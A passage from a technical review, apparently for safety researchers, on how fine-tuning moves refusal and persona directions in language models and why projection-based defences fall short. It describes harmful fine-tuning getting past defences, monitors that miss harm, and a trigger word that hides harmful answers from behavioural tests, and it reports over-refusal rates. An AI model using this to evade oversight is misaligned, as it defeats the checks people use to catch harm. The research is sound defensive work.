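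The penalty's control over harmful prompts is also indirect, because it applies to the answers in the ordinary training set, which contains only benign examples. The refusal direction comes from the last token of both harmful and harmless prompts. Du and colleagues therefore also tried adding 1,000 safety examples so that the penalty would cover harmful requests.

### An early, strong penalty

A light penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) left reasoning accuracy intact but gave limited protection, while a strong one (α of 1 or 2) protected the model better but reduced its accuracy gains. So Du and colleagues applied the strong penalty only in an initial phase, when the drift is sharpest, and then fine-tuned without it. The initial phase took about four epochs for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen2. Half as many epochs were enough when the safety examples were used.

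Each cell below shows the attack success rate, then accuracy on 500 reasoning problems, both as percentages. The attack success rate is an average over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong early, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 41.6 | 61.2 / 66.0 | 28.8 / 66.2 | 20.5 / 66.4 | 12.9 / 67.0 |
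| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 / 73.6 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 / 63.4 | 69.1 / 75.0 | 36.3 / 74.8 | 33.5 / 75.6 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

The differences in reasoning accuracy between the fine-tuned versions are within the sampling error of about two points. The early penalty prevented much of the loss of safety in all three models. It worked least well on Llama 3. SWAT, another method that shifts more of the early learning onto robust parts of the model, did better there (31.4%).

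The safety examples account for part of the results in the last column, but only the Llama 2 experiments separate their effect from that of the early penalty. Safety examples alone reduced attack success to 35.3%, and adding the early penalty lowered it to 12.9%. When the training data also contained 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests, the figures were 46.4% and 15.2%.

Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of the lost safety, since the penalty reduces both the drift and the loss. That is plausible, but any penalty on activations limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Applying the same penalty along a random direction would test whether the refusal direction matters in particular. The comparison also leaves out refusals of harmless requests, and attack success is measured by searching for refusal phrases, so a model that refused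 too often would score well.

### Whether drift predicts harmful behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide a stronger test, because they compared training methods that move the refusal direction by different amounts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summarisation and science questions in sequence, with four versions of the loss:

L = L_task + βL_replay + αL_distil

Both extra terms use the same 500 examples, of which 350 are harmful requests and 150 are harmless requests that look suspicious. L_replay is supervised replay, which trains the model on written answers that refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. L_distil is logit distillation, which penalises differences between the model's raw scores for each possible next token and the original model's. Setting each of α and β to 0 or 1 gives the four versions.

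The table shows averages over three task orders. "Cosine" compares the final refusal direction with the original one. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the direction newly estimated from the model itself.

| Model and training | Cosine | Attack success | Over-refusal | Refusals removed by ablation |
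|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Mistral, task only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% | −29% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
| Llama, task only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
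| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% | 54% |

On Mistral, task-only training and supervised replay turned the direction by almost the same angle, about 43 and 44 degrees, but the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests after task-only training and 1.0% after supervised replay. Distillation kept the direction nearly fixed, and attack success stayed at 46.7%. A developer who chose the training method with the highest cosine would have picked distillation over supervised replay, which had far lower attack success.

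The drawback of supervised replay is that it made Mistral refuse 66.4% of the harmless requests. Checking only task scores would have missed this, because they were similar under all four versions.

In the Llama case described earlier, most refusals survived the removal of the new direction. Ablation removed only 6% of refusals on 60 harmful prompts after supervised replay, compared with 71% after distillation. With supervised replay, the figure was already just 3% after the first of the three tasks. Repeating one task order with three seeds gave similar results, 6% for replay and 69% for distillation, and a smaller check on Gemma 2 9B gave 15% and 59%.

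The newly estimated direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the replay-trained Llama, but it had almost no influence on refusal. A monitor that measured only the direction's angle or classification accuracy would have missed this.

The −29% for Mistral after task-only training mostly shows that ratios can mislead when counts are small. That model refused only about nine of the 60 prompts, so a 29% increase is two or three extra refusals.

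### Why cosine is a poor proxy

The refusal direction is the difference between two groups' mean activations, so it doesn't change when both means shift by the same amount. Suppose a toy model has two activation entries and refuses whenever the first exceeds 3.

| Version | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Cosine of new direction with old | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | Yes |
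| After training A | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | No |
| After training B | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 0.71 | Yes |

Training A lowers the first entry by 2 for every prompt. The difference between the means is still (4, 0), so the cosine between the old and new directions is exactly 1, but the model no longer refuses. Training B adds a second feature to harmful prompts, which turns the direction by 45 degrees but doesn't change refusal.

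Measuring harmful activations along the original direction, instead of estimating a new one, would catch training A. The harmful mean's component along (1, 0) falls from 4 to 2 there and stays at 4 after training B. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri track both quantities in their work on RefusalGuard. Their anchored analysis projects new activations onto the original refusal subspace. Their comparative analysis estimates the subspace again and measures

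drift = 1 − (c₁ + … + c_k)/k

where the c's are the cosines of the angles between the two k-dimensional subspaces. If k = 2 and the cosines are 0.9 and 0.5, the drift is 0.3.

Cosine also measures distance from the starting model regardless of how well that model behaved. The original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests, so staying close to it preserved that fault. On Llama, staying close preserved both low attack success and a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

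Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that drift and attack success rose closely together while they fine-tuned a Llama model on ten harmful examples. This is consistent with the Mistral results. Drift and attack success both grow over a single harmful run, and so would the total distance the weights had moved. The correlation disappears when the comparison includes training that turns the direction and makes the model safer.

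The cosine between harmful gradients can help us decide whether to trust a stored vector, but it can't show whether the model has become more harmful. In the earlier two-weight example, two models with identical behaviour had perpendicular harm directions.

### Keeping the old direction

A developer who finds that a direction has moved can keep using the old estimate, make a new one, or constrain training so that the direction moves less. Keeping the old estimate takes no extra work, and in at least one case it worked better than a new one.

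Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 7B that had lost some of its resistance to attack. They strengthened refusal by editing the weights of one layer:

W′ = W + αrrᵀW

This is the opposite of the refusal-removing edit, since it amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along r. They compared the original model's direction with one re-extracted from the medical model, using attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 31% of the time without any edit. Injecting the re-extracted direction at layer 13, where it was extracted, lowered the success rate only to 25%, while injecting the original direction at the same layer lowered it to 4%. Injecting the original direction at layer 14, where it was extracted,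 lowered the rate to 20%.

The old vector was therefore the better one, but it worked best at the new layer. Plain harmful requests already had a success rate of zero, so they couldn't show which option was better. Another test manipulated how the model samples its words. There, the original direction lowered attack success from 18.4% to 10.8% without the chat template, but raised it from 1.4% to 2.8% with it.

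Chhabra and colleagues looked for the reason inside layer 13, where the fine-tuned model wrote roughly a quarter less along both directions. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers, which now passed on different inputs, rather than from changes to layer 13's own weights. A developer who compared only those weights would have missed most of the effect.

The two directions differed in when they became active. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the layer wrote along the original direction far more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, but the contrast was weak along the re-extracted direction. The extraction procedure had picked the original direction at that last token and the new one four tokens earlier, so the comparison mixes drift in the model with a change in the token position used for extraction. The chosen layer or token position changed in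 all five fine-tuned models the researchers examined.

The experiment covers one model, and all the edits used the same α. An edit's strength grows with the square of r's length, so unless the researchers rescaled the directions to length 1, the same α gave the edits different strengths.

The full method, SPECTRA, uses the original direction but restricts the edit to the outputs most active on harmful prompts. In a finance version of Gemma 2 9B, it cut the success rate of optimised attacks from 66% to 1%. The rate fell less in Llama 2, from 66% to 43% in the law version and from 62% to 47% in the finance version. Refusals of ordinary instructions rose by 0.2 points on average across the five models, but this was an easy test because the instructions didn't resemble harmful ones.

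A fixed reference in weight space gave less consistent results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA, which passes some weight updates through a matrix built from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, and used the same matrix after every task. On Llama, it lowered attack success after task-only training from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, attack success rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. A stricter threshold cut attack success from 77.5% to 50.4% in one Mistral sequence, so the poor result may be due more to the threshold setting than to the stored matrix.

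### Estimating the direction again

Newer directions worked much better in the Olmo results, but the older direction worked better in the medical results, probably because of the kind of training in between. The old Olmo directions came from before the model learned to refuse, while the old medical direction came from an aligned model whose refusals later weakened. A sensible rule is to take the direction from the checkpoint where the behaviour was strongest, as long as no major stage of training separates that checkpoint from the current model.

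A similar problem could affect weight directions. As discussed earlier, harmful fine-tuning may yield a poor vector in a model that already complies with most harmful requests. A new harm vector might therefore be worse than one estimated before the damage. The experiments above don't test this.

When re-estimating the direction, the developer should at first keep the layer and token position fixed, because changing them along with the model makes it impossible to tell which change moved the direction. If the new direction works poorly, the developer can search other layers and positions, then test the best combination on prompts not used in the search.

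### Constraining training

RefusalGuard shows how much a constraint can protect refusal and what drawbacks it can have. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri estimate a refusal subspace once, from the aligned model, and keep it fixed so that the penalty's target can't drift with the model. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small modules that edit its activations.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 70.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 69.0% and 1.25%. Training the same small modules without the penalty also degraded the refusal subspace quickly, so freezing the weights doesn't seem to explain the protection.

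Llama scored 67.0% on school maths problems with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA. Gemma scored 60.4% and 70.5%. The researchers call the loss modest, but nine or ten points is a lot for anyone who needs the model for maths. Training on ten harmful examples teaches no maths, so these scores measure how much ability survived, not how well a model can learn a new task under the penalty.

ProCon's early penalty seems to reduce accuracy less, although the two methods were evaluated with different training data and tests. Both rely on the starting model being worth preserving, and Mistral after distillation shows what happens when it isn't. Also, only someone who controls the training run can add a constraint. A company that receives a model after a customer has fine-tuned it must either use the old direction or estimate a new one.

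A constraint meant to keep a weight direction current would have to keep the harmful gradient from changing, because the harm direction can go out of date even if the weights don't move along it.

### A routine for testing the direction again

Before further training, the developer stores the direction, the prompts and training examples used to estimate it, the layer and token position if it is an activation direction, and the results of every test below. After each stage of training, the developer measures the angle, the causal effect and the model's behaviour separately.

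**Angle.** The developer estimates the direction again from the stored examples and takes its cosine with the old one. Because both estimates use the same examples, they share sampling errors, which partly cancel in the comparison. New examples would lower the cosine even if the model hadn't changed, and the developer can measure by how much with a split-half test at a single checkpoint. If the split-half cosine is 0.95, a cosine of 0.94 between checkpoints with new examples is no evidence of drift. For a weight direction, the developer can compare harmful gradients, which takes less compute, or recompute the paired differences and compare those, which takes more.

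**Causal effect.** In separate runs, the developer removes the old direction, the new direction and a random direction from the current model, and measures the change in behaviour each time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated only the direction newly estimated at each checkpoint, which shows whether the new direction works but not whether the old one still does. For a weight direction, this step is the retained-share test, with a separate strength for each vector. The developer should report counts alongside ratios, because a ratio means little when a model refuses only nine prompts out of 60.

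**Behaviour.** The developer measures how often attacks, including jailbreaks, succeed, how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and how well it performs useful tasks. If attacks succeed on about half of 240 harmful prompts, a difference of up to about nine percentage points between two checkpoints could be due to chance. Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts usually narrows that margin.

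The angle and the causal effects together indicate which direction to use:

| Cosine of old and new | Effect of the old direction | Effect of the new direction | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Strong | Keep the old direction |
| Low | Strong | Weak | Keep the old direction and check the layer, position and data behind the new one |
| Low | Weak | Strong | Replace the old direction |
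| High or low | Weak | Weak | Search other layers and add directions before relying on either |

The developer needs to judge the model's behaviour separately from the direction. If attack success has risen from 6% to 20%, the model needs repair even when the old direction passes every other test, because the harm may come from a shift that both groups of prompts share or from a mechanism that the direction doesn't capture. If attack success is steady but both directions have lost their effect, the model may be as safe as before, but the developer can no longer use either direction to monitor it.

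Tests should be most frequent when drift is fastest. Gradient cosines and projections take little compute, so they can be run several times during the first epoch, when Du and colleagues saw the sharpest movement. The causal and behavioural tests can wait for the end of each stage, but skipping a stage is risky. In the experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, training Llama on science questions as the first task raised attack success from 5.8% to 10.4%, while sequences that ended with that task finished at 47.7% on average. Testing the science task alone would have greatly understated its effect later in a sequence. In one Mistral sequence, attack success rose to 72.9% after the second task and fell to 57.9% after the third, so a single test at the end would have missed the peak.

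## What happens when a wrong or partial direction is removed

A developer who projects an imperfect direction out of training blocks only part of the harmful movement. How much is left depends on how accurate the estimate is and how many directions the harm spans.

### How much movement is left

Let h be the true harm direction and d the estimate, both of length 1, with cosine c. If an update moves the weights by m along h, its dot product with d is mc, so projecting out d leaves

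mh − mcd

The dot product of this vector with h is m − mc². The share of the harmful movement that survives is therefore

1 − c²

For example, let h = (1, 0) and d = (0.8, 0.6), so c = 0.8. Projecting d out of the update (1, 0) leaves (0.36, −0.48). The update still moves 0.36 along h, and it now also changes the second weight.

If c is the cosine between the estimated and true directions, the share of harmful movement that survives removal is 19% at c = 0.9, 36% at c = 0.8 and 82% at c = 0.42. Blocking 90% of the movement requires a cosine of about 0.95. The split-half test gives a quick forecast of the surviving share. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.64 implies a c of about 0.8, so about 36% of the harmful movement will survive, and more if the two halves also share a format or tone.

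Using too few directions has a similar drawback. If harmful training spreads its movement evenly over k perpendicular directions, removing one of them perfectly leaves (k − 1)/k of the movement's squared length, or 80% for k = 5. If the estimated direction has a cosine of only c with that one and is perpendicular to the others, removing it leaves 1 − c²/k, or 87% for c = 0.8 and k = 5.

These shares measure movement in weight space and don't translate directly into rates of harmful answers. In the earlier two-route example, the model still gave harmful answers to half of the requests with the stronger route closed.

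### Why training can use what is left

Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. Projecting the unit vector d out of g leaves g − (g · d)d, which is zero only if g lies along d. Otherwise, a small enough gradient descent step using the remainder still makes harmful answers more likely.

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a randomly chosen unblocked direction is almost certain to work. It considers rank-one updates baᵀ to a weight matrix, where the read part a is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the write part b, starting from zero. If G is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the whole matrix, the gradient with respect to b is Ga.

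Training is stuck at the start only if Ga = 0. If G isn't zero, the vectors that satisfy Ga = 0 form a lower-dimensional subspace. A random vector has zero probability of lying in that subspace, just as a random point in a plane has zero probability of lying on a given line. So with probability 1, some small change to b lowers the harmful loss.

The argument holds only if the gradient is non-zero and the step is short enough for the gradient to describe the loss accurately. The model at (0, 0) in the earlier two-weight example fails the first condition because its harmful gradient is zero. If a defence blocks some directions, the part of the gradient outside them must also be non-zero. Lu and colleagues infer this from the small number of dimensions that defences block. A gradient could still lie entirely inside a small subspace, but an estimated direction is very unlikely to be accurate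 enough to capture all of it.

The argument shows that progress is possible, but not that it is fast. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and a random unit vector a, ‖Ga‖ is typically ‖G‖/√4,096, so a short step through a typically lowers the loss only about 1/64 as much as an equally long step along the full gradient. A first step that lowers the loss also doesn't guarantee that training will reach a harmful model, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

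They therefore tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with eight random choices of a. Harmful behaviour returned in all eight runs, and a classifier marked more than 65% of the answers harmful. The cosines between weight updates from different runs were below 0.01 in absolute value, which the researchers take as evidence that the model can become harmful in many independent ways.

That last conclusion is a bit too strong. Random read directions alone make the cosine between rank-one updates tiny, even if all eight runs wrote exactly the same vectors. The runs show that blocking a few read directions is a poor defence, but blocking the directions the updates write might have stopped several of them at once.

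Lu and colleagues instead constrain the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it chooses the next token. For a few harmful prompts, they penalise any change in that vector during fine-tuning. Averaged over four tasks with 10% harmful data, 5.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 70.7% for undefended models and 62.3% for Booster. In one of these tasks, applying the same penalty at layer 2 left 76.8% of answers harmful, and applying it at layer 30 of 32 left 55.9%. Later layers could apparently rebuild the harmful behaviour after an earlier constraint, so the layer at which a developer blocks harm seems to matter as much as the direction they block.

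### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf's July 2026 experiments on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct show how much the result of removing a subspace depends on where a developer removes it. The subspace encodes a persona, meaning the kind of speaker the model represents itself as.

Nadaf extracted it before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model answered 12 questions in each of four areas (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt.
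2. It then read each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a cautious one. The answer's tokens were identical both times.
3. Subtracting the mean activation over the answer in the cautious reading from the mean in the reckless reading gave one difference vector per question and layer.
4. A singular value decomposition of these differences gave the leading four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

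The words don't change, so the differences can't come from what the answer says. They can still include some writing style, since the model may predict a different style for a reckless writer. In a related comparison using subspaces pooled over many layers, about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

The main experiment fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations at all three layers:

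x′ = x − QQᵀx

Here x is the activation, and the columns of Q are the four directions at that layer. Nadaf applied the projection to every token throughout training, then switched it off before testing the model on questions mostly unrelated to finance.

Three other experiments used the same subspace. One projected it out of the weight gradient, so that training couldn't change the matrices' output along it. Another kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. The last projected the subspace out of the activations of an already misaligned model as it answered. In the table, "bad advice" is the share of answers in the trained area that matched the harmful training.

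| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it | Bad advice without it | Bad advice with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 90% | 0% |
| Project out of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | 80% | 82% |
| Keep only this part of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | 80% | 51% |
| Project out of activations after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | – | – |

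Projecting a random rank-four subspace out of the activations during training left misalignment at 27.5%, so removing four arbitrary directions was not enough to prevent it. The effect also held for a second epoch and for a model trained on extreme sports advice. Adding the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while nearly all the text stayed coherent. This is good evidence that the subspace matters for this kind of misalignment.

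The projection on the weight gradient had no effect, probably because weights can affect a direction without writing along it. Suppose the persona direction is the first of two activation entries, and the projection lets a trained matrix write only to the second. If the matrix writes (0, 3) and a later, frozen layer adds the second entry to the first, the activation becomes (3, 3), so the persona component is 3 even though no trained weight wrote to it. Projecting the persona direction out of the activations after that layer would return the component to zero.

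In the third row of the table, weight updates confined to the subspace still produced some misalignment. This is consistent with the subspace being a sufficient route to misalignment but not the only one. The weight and activation experiments trained different sets of matrices, so each result is best compared with its own control.

### The weight edit and the 97% figure

Nadaf also edited weights directly. One edit projected the persona subspace out of six matrices in the original model, two at each of the three layers, so that their outputs had no component in it. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to remove.

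There was no training after the edit, so "re-forms" does not mean that the removed weights grew back. The 97% was measured in activations. Many other matrices write to the same residual stream, and these evidently still supplied the persona component.

A second test added the persona direction to the edited model's activations. Misaligned answers started to become more likely at the same added amount as in the unedited model, and their probability rose slightly faster as the amount increased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the vector is added directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, so the edit could hardly have stopped it. The test mainly shows that later layers still respond to the direction. It also compared only the probabilities of fixed answers, without generating new ones.

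In the closest test of a subspace taken from harmful weight updates, blocking the subspace had a small effect. Nadaf combined the updates of three misaligned models into a rank-eight subspace of the directions they wrote to, then blocked a new fine-tune from writing there. Without the block, about 17% of the new update's squared length in the write matrices lay in that subspace, a hundred times the chance level. The block reduced this to 0.08%, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, a drop within the sampling error for 700 answers per model.

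That outcome fits the calculation above. A block that removes 17% of the squared length leaves 83%, which is almost the same amount that remains after removing one direction with a cosine of 0.42.

### How far these results go

These results come from one model and one single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated the full set of experiments. The random control for the main result is also weak. It removes the same number of directions, but the model uses the persona subspace much more than a random one, so removing the persona subspace disturbs the activations more.

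More seriously, the successful projection also removed the narrow behaviour the model was trained on. Bad financial advice fell from 90% to zero, though Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss before running the experiment. Losing bad advice is welcome, but the experiment can't show that a developer could remove a fine-tune's broader harm and keep its intended lesson. The projection may have stopped the model from representing any bad character, including a villain in a story.

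The measurement adds to the uncertainty. The same kind of alignment score measures both broad misalignment and bad advice, so anything that makes all answers look more aligned will lower both. A harmless fine-tune kept its behaviour under the projection, but this was almost guaranteed for the same reason.

Testing the model with the projection still on would also help, because the model might have learned the bad advice in a form that works only when the persona component is missing. None of the reported experiments tested this.

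The result may not extend to a model that learns to comply with harmful requests. Broad misalignment is a side effect of training on bad financial advice, so the training loss gives little direct reward for finding another way to produce it. When the training data contain harmful compliance, the loss rewards any way of producing it, which could explain why the single-layer constraints tested by Lu and colleagues failed.

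### Why defences erode with more training

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) studies what happens to 15 defences when malicious fine-tuning continues for longer. Developers apply these defences before releasing a model's weights, and each prepares the model for a limited attack. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights or activations, and others remove information from its current internal vectors. Others, such as Booster, simulate a short attack during safety training. The rest train the model so that harmful learning damages its useful abilities.

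None of these defences can be enforced after release. The model leaves the region that the defence prepared once training moves the weights far enough. Subtracting a harm direction before release has the same weakness, because later training can move the weights back along that direction even if it was estimated perfectly.

The researchers tested six of the defences on four chat models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. After every run, the model gave more harmful answers than the released model. The average increase was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, every defended model scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

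Even a small increase in score counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's score at or below 0.069 throughout, although that model started with much lower general ability than the undefended version (0.425 against 0.664). Each run used a single seed, and all runs used the same harmful dataset. The results support the claim that resistance to a short attack is little evidence of resistance to a longer one, but they don't show that every defence must eventually fail.

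### Telling the failures apart

Removing an imperfect direction can change nothing, increase harm, make the model less useful, or cause a monitor to miss harm that grows elsewhere. In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes copies of a model on partly harmful data and projects out the direction d in some of the runs.

| Run | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy | Harmless requests refused | Movement along d |
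|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing projected out | 40% | 70% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Random direction projected out | 40% | 70% | 5% | 1.0 |
| d projected out, no effect | 39% | 70% | 5% | 0 |
| d projected out, opposite effect | 52% | 70% | 5% | 0 |
| d projected out, lost utility | 12% | 55% | 5% | 0 |
| d projected out, over-refusal | 12% | 70% | 40% | 0 |

A developer who measured only harmful answers would accept the last two runs. The final column is zero in all four runs with d projected out, so tracking d can't distinguish them.

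### No effect

A removal has no effect if the harmful rate stays within the sampling error of both the ordinary run and the random control. Nadaf's gradient projection is a clear example, with a harmful rate of 26.6% against 26.7%.

Before concluding that the direction d is wrong or partial, the developer should check the saved weights to see whether training still moved them along d. Many optimisers rescale the step for each weight separately, so projecting d out of the gradient doesn't guarantee that the final update has no component along d. For example, if d is (0.8, 0.6), the gradient (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to it. An optimiser that gives both weights a step of equal size would subtract a multiple of (1, −1) instead, and (1, −1) has a dot product of 0.2 with d.

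If the block did hold but harmful answers did not drop, the estimated direction may be almost perpendicular to the actual harm direction, or the model may produce the harm by other routes. A new estimate with a higher split-half cosine would help with the first problem. The second calls for blocking more directions or blocking them in a different place. The unprotected run also needs to produce enough harmful answers for a drop to be detectable.

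### The opposite effect

Removing a direction can increase harm, as it did when Li and colleagues removed an insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report a similar failure during training. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from a persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held across three training seeds. Steering along random directions left the rate at or below the baseline, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

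Nadaf summarises their explanation as the optimiser compensating for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad advice requires a persona component of 2, and steering subtracts 1 during training. The weights then learn to produce 3, so the component is 3 once steering is turned off. Projection doesn't create an incentive to compensate, because it sets the component to zero however much the weights produce. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning perpendicular to the direction reduced misalignment, which fits this account.

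The fine-tuning method can reverse which way a model's activations move along the persona direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the shift in its activations had a cosine of +0.17 with that direction under rank-one LoRA and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning produced almost no broad misalignment (0.3%, compared with 3.4% for low-rank LoRA). A correction based on the LoRA runs would push a fully fine-tuned model further in the direction it was already moving.

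Geometry alone can also cause a small version of this failure. Take h = (1, 0) and d = (0.8, 0.6) again, with the harmless update (0, −1), which doesn't move along h. Its dot product with d is −0.6, so projecting out d gives (0.48, −0.64), which moves 0.48 in the harmful direction. The developer can avoid this by projecting out d only when the update has a positive dot product with it. As long as c is positive, that rule can't increase an update's movement along h.

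To catch the opposite effect, the developer has to compare the harmful rate with the rates for both the unprotected run and the original model. The test should allow for both increases and decreases in the rate, and the developer should run it with the intervention on and off.

### Lost utility and over-refusal

An inaccurate direction costs more when a developer subtracts it. To cancel a harmful movement of length m, the developer has to subtract (m/c)d, which also moves the model sideways by

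m√(1 − c²)/c

At c = 0.8, the sideways movement is 0.75 times as long as the harmful movement that the removal cancels, and at c = 0.42 it is 2.2 times as long. As the estimate gets worse, the developer has to make larger unrelated changes to remove the same harm. Whether those changes damage the model depends on what they do.

Accurate removal can also damage useful behaviour that shares directions with the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections reduced harm and maths ability together. Nadaf's rank-eight block in weight space did more specific damage, sharply reducing the model's preference for providing requested content, such as a villain's dialogue, explanations of malware and criticism of insecure code, over refusing. The average log-probability margin in favour of such answers fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking a random subspace left it at 9.56. A maths test would not reveal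 this loss, which a security researcher would notice.

A model can also appear safer because it has become less capable. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, a defended Qwen3 model's harmfulness rose to 0.363, then fell to 0.241 by the end of training. Its score on general tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the whole run. A developer who looked only at the last harmfulness score might have concluded that the defence had started to recover, when the model may have become worse at answering anything.

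Over-refusal needs its own test, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Such prompts revealed over-refusal in the pruned Llama model. Exam-style questions, such as those in *A Few Steps Further*, can't reveal it, because the model still has the knowledge but refuses to share it.

### A monitor that stays quiet

Once a developer blocks movement along d, they can no longer detect harm by measuring that movement. It would be near zero whether the block had prevented the harm completely or training had made the model harmful by changing the weights in other directions.

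When Nadaf blocked a rank-eight subspace of weight space, the constrained update had only 0.08% of its squared length in that subspace, less than a random update would have. Monitoring the subspace would have shown almost no harmful movement, even though about one in five of the model's answers was still misaligned.

Broader measurements can also fail to detect harm. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while penalizing its distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. In another run, which penalized changes to activations, the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% while the average change in activations stayed nearly constant.

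The penalties were there to keep these measurements flat, so distance may still be useful in ordinary training. But the experiments do show that a developer can't use the same number as both the constraint and the alarm. A better alarm is a harm direction estimated from different data and kept out of the constraint, along with regular tests of behaviour.

Behavioural tests can miss harmful behaviour that depends on a trigger. Lu and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests except when a particular word followed them. A model defended with Booster gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests without the trigger and 63.2% with it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test for it directly, so a low rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful prompts doesn't rule out this kind of training.

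### When partial removal is still useful

Removing part of a harm direction may still be worthwhile if it makes harmful training slower or more expensive. In the simplest case, where the harmful gradient stays constant along h and the step size is fixed, each step moves only 1 − c² times as far along h as it would without the removal. Training then needs 1/(1 − c²) times as many steps to cover the same distance, which is 2.8 times as many at c = 0.8 and 1.2 times as many at c = 0.42.

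This estimate is optimistic for the defender. A higher learning rate can make up for smaller steps, and optimisers such as AdamW do some of this automatically. The harmful gradient can also change direction during training, so that more of the progress happens outside the blocked direction.

To show that a defence increases the training needed to make a model harmful, a developer should plot harmfulness and useful ability against the amount of training, as Zloczower and colleagues did at 21 checkpoints. The developer must also run the same training on the undefended model, and should run it on a copy with a random direction removed. For each level of harm, the developer then divides the training needed with the defence by the training needed without it.

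The invented results below show the number of steps that each run needs.

| Harmful answers reached | Nothing removed | Random direction removed | d removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 105 | 280 |
| 40% | 300 | 310 | 420 |
| 60% | 800 | 820 | 830 |

Removing d means an attacker needs 2.8 times as much training to reach the first level of harm, but the ratio falls to 1.4 at the second level and about 1.04 at the third. The random control accounts for most of that last increase. If the defense lasted, the ratio would stay well above the random control's at every level. That result would also have to hold across several seeds, with the attacker's best learning rate chosen for each run, since a rate that suits the undefended model may be unusually slow for the defended one.

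A defence can also make an attack less worthwhile by leaving the harmful model less useful. To show this, the attacked model must be clearly less capable than an undefended model with the same level of harm, and the attack must have caused the loss. If the defended model already scored low at release, ordinary users would be worse off too. In one defended Llama 2 run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while general ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attack did not make the model less useful. In most of their defended runs, harmfulness started to rise within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended models, which suggests that these defences added little delay.

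How much a delay helps depends on who controls the training. In the invented example, a company that limits its customers to 250 training steps would keep harmful answers below 20%, while the undefended model would pass that level after 100 steps. Someone with a copy of the weights could keep training and would need only 30 extra steps to reach 60%.
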